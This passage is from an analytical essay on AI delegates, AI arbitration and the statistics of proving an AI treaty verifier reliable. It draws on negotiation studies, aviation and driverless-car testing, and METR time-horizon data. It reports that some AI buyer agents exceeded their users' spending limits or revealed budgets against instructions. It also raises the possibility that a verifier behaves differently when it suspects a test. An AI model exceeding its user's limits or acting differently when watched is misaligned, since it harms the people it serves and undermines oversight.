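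Later work has tried to save participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, who would otherwise have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This would let far more people take part, but it also removes some of the checking that made the original system tolerant of errors. If nobody reads the drafts, the representatives have to be reliable enough to object to them on their users' behalf.

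### Delegates that can close a deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office marketplace in December 2025 where Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees without asking them to approve the deals. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. The AI delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees were broadly satisfied, though one employee's delegate bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

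Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented some people and the smaller Haiku 4.5 represented others. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A rule requiring people to approve deals would probably have prevented the second snowboard, but it would have done little about the worse prices Haiku users got. A government might likewise reject an absurd treaty but approve one in which it conceded slightly too much in every clause.

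In a larger experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. In 19.2% of negotiations among the weakest group of models, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest.

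Better AI therefore removed almost all of these errors, at least in a game where the prompts gave the rules and payoffs. A simple program could catch the rest by calculating the profit before the agent signs, as Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models. An AI negotiating a treaty would be harder to protect this way, because governments have no formula for the value of an extra inspection or a lower limit on missiles.

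Avoiding a loss is also easier than getting a fair share. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Instructions about how patient each agent should be had the largest effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain. Two states with equally capable delegates might therefore get a lopsided deal because one of them gave its delegate poor instructions about patience.

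It is less clear how much other instructions matter. Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect in Anthropic's market after the researchers controlled for higher asking prices. But *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analysed about 120,000 negotiations from a competition to write the best instructions, found that warmth, dominance and planning affected results, as negotiation theory predicts.

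*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how strong and weak AI agents fared against each other when haggling over electronics, vehicles and property. Weak sellers earned 9.5% less against a strong buyer than a strong seller did, and weak buyers paid about 2% more against a strong seller. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers then raised their asking prices towards that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

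An AI model that bargains well may still disobey its user. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in the study but exceeded its user's spending limit 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The worst model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 11.8% of the time. These models are old, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that newer ones make far fewer such errors.

Models have also been poor at using what they know about an opponent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood it early but did not reliably get better deals from it, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while humans made strategic concessions guided partly by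 fairness. Agreeing too readily becomes dangerous when an AI delegate can sign a deal without asking for approval.

### Arbitration with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened an AI arbitrator to the public in November 2025. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that the system handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Both sides must agree to use it.

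AAA's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and correct the AI's summaries of them.
2. The AI analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
3. The AI drafts an award.
4. The human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final award.

The parties can catch a misreading of their own case, but they never see the draft award or the analysis behind it, so only the human reviewer can catch errors in them. If the AI got one draft in ten wrong and the reviewer caught eight out of ten errors, 2% of awards would be wrong. If the reviewer trusted the AI and caught only two out of ten, 8% would be wrong. The reliability of the arrangement therefore depends on how carefully reviewers check a fluent draft.

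The association advertises savings of 20 to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost, but gives no accuracy figure. One useful figure would be how often the human arbitrators change the outcome in the AI's draft, though there was little to measure at first. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. A party that expects to win under the usual procedure has little reason to agree to a new one.

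The association also sells an advisory version, the Resolution Simulator, which predicts from one side's documents how an arbitrator might decide. A wrong prediction might lead a company to reject a good settlement, but the company can ask its lawyers for a second opinion first. The same mistake in a binding award would be much harder to correct.

Courts may be a further check. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award has no obvious errors, such as invented cases. Rival states often have no court that both would obey, so they would have to catch a bad ruling before it took effect or accept it.

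### Why a perfect mediator still cannot find every deal

Even an error-free mediator would depend on what the parties told it, and they may gain by lying. Suppose a seller values a painting at either $20 or $100, and a buyer values it at either $40 or $120. Each person's two possible values are equally likely, whatever the other person's value is, and each person knows only their own.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Gain from a sale |
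|---|---|---|
| $20 | $40 | $20 |
| $20 | $120 | $100 |
| $100 | $120 | $20 |
| $100 | $40 | None |

Suppose a seller values an item at either $20 or $100 and a buyer values it at either $40 or $120, with each value equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, arranges a sale if the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. If the seller is honest, a buyer who values the item at $120 and says so pays $70 half the time and $110 the other half, for an average gain of $30. If that buyer claims $40 instead, the price is $30 when the seller's value is $20 and there is no sale when it is $100, so the average gain rises to $45. A seller who values the item at $20 has the same incentive to claim $100. If both lie, the mediator arranges no sale, and they miss a trade that would have made them $100 better off in total.

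Changing the price does not solve the problem. A buyer who values the painting at $40 will not pay more than that on average, so a $120 buyer who pretends to be one gains at least $80 when there is a sale. The lie leads to a sale half the time, so it is worth at least $40 on average. To make honesty as attractive, the mediator must leave an honest $120 buyer with an average gain of at least $40, and an honest $20 seller with the same. The buyer has the high value half the time and the seller has the low value half the time, so together they need an average gain of at least $40. But the sales create only $35 on average (the gains in the table add up to $140 over four equally likely cases), which is $5 too little.

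Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this result in 1983. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose private values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. If both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can ensure that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This holds even for procedures that allow bluffing. If one of those worked, a mediator could ask both sides for their true values and bluff on their behalf, and that would be a working procedure based on honest answers, which the proof rules out.

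The loss may be small. In the painting example, the mediator could set prices of $40, $70 and $100 for the three possible sales and randomly cancel one in six of the sales that would gain only $20. Lying would then bring no advantage, and the parties would keep $33.33 of the possible $35, or about 95%. But the mediator must actually cancel some deals that both sides want, which would be hard to justify if the deal were a ceasefire.

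Forethought accepts that, as such theorems imply, misleading a mediator will sometimes be worthwhile. It suggests designing systems in which lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to identify. More capable delegates might be better at finding those circumstances, so progress in AI could make the problem worse as well as better.

AI could help by changing the conditions that the theorem assumes. An AI that audited the seller's accounts confidentially would leave the seller less private information to lie about. This would work better for a factory's costs than for how badly a government wants peace, which may not be recorded anywhere. The theorem also does not apply when both sides already know that some deal is worthwhile. If the seller's value were either $20 or $30, a fixed price of $35 would always produce a sale without either side revealing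 its value. Rivals are in the same position if both know that a particular treaty would leave them better off than an arms race, although they may still argue over who gets the larger share.

In Liang and Xu's bargaining game, AI agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal players with the same private information would need 1.25. Private information explains why even ideal players sometimes need a second round, but most of the agents' extra rounds came from the way they bargained. If waiting reduces the value of a deal, the agents' delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. The strongest models took slightly longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75), so greater capability has not yet removed this waste.

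### High stakes without high reliability

Forethought thinks that people can already experiment with automated negotiation when little is at stake, but that the security needed for high-stakes use "isn't possible today". It also thinks the full version of AI arbitration is not yet possible, because nobody can make a system fair enough or prove that it is neutral.

The experiments support the claim about low stakes. AI delegates sold real snowboards, and AI mediators wrote statements that groups preferred to those written by a person. The slow uptake of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator suggests that a system can be ready for simple disputes before people are willing to use it.

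The evidence about high stakes points the same way but is less direct, because none of these experiments pitted a broker against an intelligence service. Some of the buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested revealed their budget to a seller that merely asked, and the protected models in Duddu and He's prototype still leaked private information in up to 5% of manipulative attempts. Newer models may leak less, but a mediator between nuclear powers would face much more determined attempts to extract secrets.

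Forethought's judgement fits brokers that hold both sides' secrets or make binding decisions. It is too pessimistic about advisory uses, which can tolerate errors even when the stakes are very high. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, said AI could propose a draft diplomatic agreement and help express Russia's position more accurately. The Russian news outlet RBC reports that he also urged people to check AI's answers and keep control. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Dmitriev said he was using AI to work out details of a peace agreement with Ukraine.

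Dmitriev used AI to assist one side, not to mediate. Human negotiators on both sides can reject whatever it drafts, so it can be useful in these talks even if it is unreliable. But what its user tells it must stay secret, and a negotiator who describes a government's real position to a commercial model may be disclosing it to the company that runs the model. Dmitriev did not name the model he used. Professional mediators are also learning to use such tools, and *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026), an Open Knowledge Foundation newsletter, announces a course for them.

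## Demonstrating that a verifier is reliable

A verifier could be right 99.9% of the time without anyone having good evidence of it. An attacker usually doesn't need such evidence, because it can try an untested tool on real targets and see what happens. A state that limits its own AI programme in return for a rival's promise wants the evidence before it signs, because it might otherwise discover that the verifier is unreliable only after the rival's secret system is running. A treaty therefore has to wait until both sides have good reason to trust the verifier, which could be years after the verifier becomes reliable enough.

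### The rule of three

Suppose a verifier has a probability *p* of failing on each of *n* independent trials. Its chance of getting through all of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

By the rule of three, a verifier that completes *n* trials without failure has, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n*. A verifier with a higher failure rate would have less than about a 5% chance of a clean record.

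| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials without failure | Time at 50 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 6 years |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 60 years |
| 99.9999% (one failure in a million) | 3 million | 60,000 years |

Running 300 trials on a verifier gives a tester only evidence about its reliability. An attacker whose tool works once in 100 tries also needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of success, but by then the attacker has probably achieved its goal.

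A verifier that just meets the 99% reliability standard will probably fail the test. Even one with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the standard allows, would get through 300 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. One with a failure rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. Testers can allow one mistake if they run more trials, since one failure in 473 trials supports the same claim as none in 299.

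The trials also have to be independent. If inspectors make 300 visits to 30 sites, and the verifier always gives the same verdict at the same site, they have only 30 independent trials. A record with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Even the six-year figure in the table is optimistic, because it applies only to false alarms. Almost all real inspections are of compliant sites, and these can't show how often a verifier misses violations. If one site in 1,000 is in violation, 50 randomly chosen inspections a year would include a violation about once every 20 years, and collecting 300 violations would take 6,000 years.

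### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers have struggled with this problem for decades. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

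Testing cannot show that software meets such a target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run it for about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

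Engineers can try to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

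Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, each on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so versions that share no code can still fail on the same ones. Showing that these common-cause failures are rare enough would take as many trials as testing the whole system.

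A long record of success also supports weaker conclusions than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who knows nothing else about a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Similarly, 300 inspections without a mistake would justify about even odds that the next 300 will be free of mistakes.

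An observer with good independent reasons to trust the system can be more confident that it is reliable. Such confidence is difficult for rivals to reach, because the same tests have to convince a government that initially suspected the verifier was rigged.

### Testing a slow system quickly

Butler and Finelli were pessimistic except about systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run fast. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it against the flight computer's standard in a little over a year. They thought running tests faster would rarely help, because a flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second.

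A treaty verifier is much closer to the exception. Real inspections are infrequent, while a thousand copies of an AI verifier that took ten minutes per case could complete 3 million test cases in three weeks. The parties would therefore have enough computing power to run the tests needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million.

Testing would still require 3 million realistic cases, each with the correct answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing the debate nearly 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up and the answer key can be trusted. If the key is wrong once in a thousand cases, it cannot support a claim about one failure in a million. If an AI model writes the cases, it may leave out the kinds of violation that similar models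 tend to miss.

### Driverless cars as a comparison

Cars are a useful comparison because they have had far more testing than any treaty verifier could get. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate that low to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

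Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough. The worst failures are the hardest to measure because they are the rarest, and each improvement in safety makes them harder to measure.

Google test-drove its self-driving cars for about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 11 years after testing began. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

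Regulators therefore let the service start with only a small fraction of the evidence that Kalra and Paddock described, and nearly all the rest came from carrying passengers. There is still little evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely reach 95% confidence.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often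 than human drivers* reports that the study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that a separate incident in San Francisco had involved highway patrol vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* points out that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year.

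The ban is consistent with the safety figures, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still behave dangerously around freeway construction, which makes up very little of its driving. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair may fail or introduce a new fault, and that confidence in the repair comes only from running the repaired system for a long time.

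### What carries over to treaties

Both lessons apply to a treaty verifier. Its average accuracy could hide a type of site where it usually fails, and the parties could not assume a repair had worked until they tested the new version.

In other respects, Waymo had an easier task than a verifier would. A crash leaves damage and often injuries, and Waymo has to report its crashes to federal safety authorities, though its data are limited to roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A violation that a verifier misses may leave no record. If East Germany had not announced that it was destroying its undeclared SS-23 missiles, the INF Treaty's record would have looked better than it was.

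The rule of three applies only if future cases resemble the trials. A verifier that made no errors on 300 typical cases could still fail every time against a disguise that a state had designed to fool it. Construction crews, by contrast, don't study Waymo's software to work out how to lure a car through the cones.

Waymo could also compare its cars with human drivers, because police and insurers record how often people crash. Nobody has comparable figures for how often human treaty inspectors miss violations, so the parties could not easily accept a verifier on the grounds that it was better than the people it replaced.

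### New versions and old evidence

The evidence about an AI verifier can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that test results apply only to the exact system tested, and that engineers have to retest the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. If the parties carried out 50 inspections a year and replaced the model every six months, each version would be used in only 25 inspections, and a perfect record would show only that its failure rate was below about 11%.

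The parties could keep the same model for years, but this would give a host time to search for the model's weaknesses with the help of newer AI. As a compromise, they could run every new version through the accumulated test cases before it replaces the old one. This is quick and would catch many new faults, but the cases become less useful if the host obtains them or if they end up in the new model's training data.

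Test results are also a poorer guide to real inspections if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

### Planted mock violations

The parties can make up for the shortage of real violations by planting mock ones. A state might hide a rack of undeclared chips, or add a forbidden training run to a set of computing records, and see whether the verifier reports it. The table gives the number of independent mock violations needed for 95% confidence.

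| Detection probability to demonstrate | If the verifier finds them all | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The top three rows show the detection probabilities that nuclear inspectors commonly plan for. If an agreement needed no higher probability, testing the verifier would take a few dozen mock violations, which two governments could probably arrange within a year. Only an agreement that needed 99% or more would require hundreds of mock violations, and the physical ones would be slow and expensive to stage.

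Measuring how often a verifier raises false alarms doesn't require staged violations, but it may require many more trials. If governments had to act on a single check, they might be able to tolerate one false accusation per 9,500 compliant sites, as in the earlier example. Demonstrating that the verifier meets that standard would take about 28,500 checks of compliant sites without a false alarm. An AI verifier that checked 90 sites every day would make almost 33,000 checks in a year. But if it tends to misread the same sites in the same way, those checks provide much less evidence than the same number of independent checks would.

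The results of mock violations depend on who plants them. A state that might want to cheat later would keep its best disguises secret, so a test that relied on the inspected state would make the verifier look more reliable than it was. The inspecting state has a stronger reason to look for weaknesses. It could stage violations at its own sites, using the best disguises its intelligence agencies can devise, and reward its testers for each violation the verifier misses. The test would still cover only the disguises that the testers thought of.

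Mock violations work best when they are mixed unannounced into ordinary inspections, because neither the staff nor the model can then prepare for them. But the verifier might report a mock violation as real and start a crisis, or a government caught cheating might claim it was only running a test. As a precaution, the state planting a mock violation could give the other side a digital fingerprint of a sealed description beforehand. After the alarm, it would open the description, and the other side could check that it matched the fingerprint. The parties would also have to limit the number and size of mock violations, so that nobody could register a real programme as a test.

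### Joint exercises

A joint exercise tests the whole process, including access to the site, the transmission of data and the final decision. In a 1988 exercise, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The measurements helped to clear the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. By the rule of three, two explosions provide almost no evidence about a failure rate. But they exposed an error that had persisted for years in yield estimates from distant seismic stations, because analysts finally had a reliable measurement to compare with their estimate.

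A few trials with known answers may be more useful than many without them, particularly when the parties suspect a common-cause failure. Both sides also see the same result, which helps build joint trust. But the host cooperates in these exercises, so they only show how the verifier performs when the host gives access on time and keeps honest records. The parties still need mock violations that someone has tried hard to hide.

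### Incident reports

The parties can learn from the verifier's mistakes once it is in use, provided they also record how many checks it made. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 disengagements (times when a test car left self-driving mode) from four companies' tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by number of disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to improve slightly over the period, but its disengagements varied so much from month to month that the trend could not be statistically distinguished from no change.

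A treaty's incident reports would need the same care. A list of incidents doesn't show whether false alarms occur once in 100 checks or once in 10,000. States might also hesitate to share reports of missed mock violations, because each report describes a disguise that works. They could share false alarms immediately but withhold the details of a missed violation until engineers had repaired the fault and tested the repair.

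### Proofs for the parts that can be specified

Engineers could in principle check some parts of a verifier by mathematical proof instead of trials. A proof can cover every possible input at once. For example, it could show that a program releases only "YES" or "NO", or that it accepts no sensor reading without a valid signature. But engineers cannot prove that an AI model will recognise a forbidden research project, because nobody can write down exactly what the model should recognise.

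A proof also applies to a description of a system, and the real system may differ from it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they did not yet do so for any problem. By 2011 they found that the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting evidence on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

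In *Design for Validation*, another NASA paper, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. For a treaty verifier, this would mean putting the signature checks, the counting rules and the limits on output into small separate programs, and using the AI model only for questions that need judgement. The parties could then prove the small programs correct and use mock violations to test only the model.

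## Converting the reliability gap into time

Attack tools arrive before verifiers, and how much this matters depends on how long the delay is. The most useful data for estimating the delay come from METR, which measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects tasks that software can score and pays skilled professionals to complete them. A task's length is the time these professionals need. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon at a given success rate is the task length at which the curve crosses that rate. An agent with a 50% horizon (T50) of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two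 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's running time, which is usually much shorter.

The standard curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/T50)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* controls how steeply that chance falls. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at *p* = T50 × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*)

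If *β* is 1, T80 is a quarter of T50, and T99 is 1/99 of it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 of them take humans eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. METR therefore warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

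### The latest figures

In early 2026 METR estimated the T50 of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its T80 at about 70 minutes. The T50 estimate was already very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new report with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Since METR's headline horizon is T50, this puts T50 at roughly 40 hours, though Faisal reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Extrapolations from METR's chart that Faisal cites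 imply a T80 of about 5 to 11 hours.

The doubling time depends on the period.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (METR calls this 7 months) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 report | About 3.6 months |

The calculations below mostly use 4.3 months, which is based on several years of models and has a published confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Using 3.6 months instead would make every delay about a sixth shorter.

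Doubling times are more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human completion times and with failed human attempts included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

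### From two horizons to a delay

Suppose that an attack has just become usable on tasks of a certain length, and that the horizon at the verifier's higher required reliability is still *R* times shorter. If that horizon doubles every *D* months, it needs log2(*R*) doublings to catch up, so

delay = *D* × log2(*R*)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes, so *R* is about 4, or two doublings. If the doubling time is 7 months, models would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks that such a model could do half the time about 14 months later. If the doubling time is 4.3 months, they would do so after 8.6 months.

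An error that makes all the horizons too long by the same factor cancels out of *R*, so the formula can work even if nobody knows exactly how long the tasks are. But it needs the ratio between a horizon METR can measure and one it can't. METR estimates that measuring T99 would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, more than its whole January suite contains. The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless model would score 98%, and its measured T99 would be zero. Any figure for T99 therefore depends on an assumed curve.

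### A constant rate of failure

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate decays like a radioactive element:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work then has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps and one failed step ruined the whole attempt. The ratio between the horizons at success rates *p* and *q* is ln(*p*)/ln(*q*). For 50% and 99%,

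*R* = ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) = 0.6931/0.01005 ≈ 69

and log2(69) is about 6.1. T99 would therefore trail T50 by 6.1 × 7 ≈ 43 months, or 3.6 years, at the old doubling time, and by 6.1 × 4.3 ≈ 26 months, or 2.2 years, at the newer one. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, which adds 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the newer rate.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts that T80 is about a third of T50. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, T80 was about a quarter of T50, a difference within the margin of error.

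### A failure rate that falls during the task

Ord withdrew the hypothesis nine months later. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

*p* = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The parameter *λ* sets the overall length scale, and *k* describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found values of *k* significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

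That sounds like good news for reliability, but it makes the 99% horizon much shorter. If the curve has to pass through the same T50 and more of the failures come early, there must be more failures on short tasks. The new ratio is the old one raised to the power 1/*k*, so the number of doublings is the old number divided by *k*:

*R* = 69^(1/0.6) ≈ 1,160

delay = 4.3 × 6.1/0.6 ≈ 44 months

The lag of T99 behind T50 therefore rises from 2.2 years to about 3.6.

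| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T50, constant rate | Lag behind T50 | Horizon as a share of T50, Weibull | Lag behind T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 7 months | 1/6.6 | 12 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 12 months | 1/23 | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 26 months | 1/1,160 | 44 months |
| 99.9% | 1/690 | 41 months | 1/54,000 | 68 months |

If today's best models have a T50 of 40 hours on checkable software work, their T99, the length of task they can do with 99% reliability, would be about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate but only about two minutes with the Weibull.

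### Why the data do not settle it

In Ord's example, METR's log-logistic curve gives a T99 20 times longer than the Weibull's. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, which would shorten the 44-month lag by 19 months, to 25, close to the constant-rate figure. The log-logistic fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

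The log-logistic isn't always the more optimistic choice, because its prediction also depends heavily on *β*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fourfold gap between T50 and T80 corresponds to a *β* of about 1, which puts T99 at 1/99 of T50. With the same formula, Opus 4.6's tenfold gap gives a *β* of about 0.6, a T99 of 19 seconds (1/2,250 of T50) and a lag of 48 months.

Failures on very easy tasks cause much of this difference. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9 and its T80 rose to about 2 hours. Those figures would reduce the lag of T99 from 48 months to 31. METR can reasonably treat the easy failures as a distortion because it mainly wants to know how long a task a model can handle, but a verifier has to worry about even occasional failures on easy cases.

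Such failures may also cap reliability. One alternative curve METR tried limits the success rate to 99.5% even for the shortest tasks, partly because people also fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 tries. With that cap, no task is short enough for 99.9% reliability. Longer horizons would not help until developers raised the cap, so the formula could not give a date for reaching 99.9%.

The Weibull also has problems at the extremes. METR's human testers had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, and Hamilton's *k* for humans is 0.37. Those figures imply that a skilled professional's T99 is less than a tenth of a second. METR notes that its testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which may explain part of this implausible result. Still, a curve that fits well between 20% and 80% can be badly wrong at 99%, which is a reason to doubt the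 Weibull's longest delays.

Better statistics can improve the estimates, but they can't supply the missing observations at 99%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fit a curve rather than a straight line to the relation between human time and AI difficulty. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 of their measures. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the horizon crosses that 2-to-30-minute range during a delay, the delay could be shorter than the formula suggests.

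### An attack at 5% and a verifier at 99%

The lag behind T50 understates the gap between attack and verification if an attacker who can retry cheaply is content with less than 50%. Suppose that an attack is worth using at a 5% success rate, that verification needs 99%, and that both tasks would take a human expert equally long. With a constant failure rate,

*R* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 2.996/0.01005 ≈ 298

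log2(298) ≈ 8.22

delay = 4.3 × 8.22 ≈ 35 months

With the Weibull,

log2(*R*) = 8.22/0.6 ≈ 13.7

delay = 4.3 × 13.7 ≈ 59 months

If verification needs only 80% reliability and the failure rate is constant, *R* is 2.996/0.2231 ≈ 13.4. That is 3.75 doublings, or 16 months. The next table repeats the calculation for other standards and adds a log-logistic curve with a *β* of 1.

| Reliability that verification needs | Constant rate | Weibull | Log-logistic |
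|---|---|---|---|
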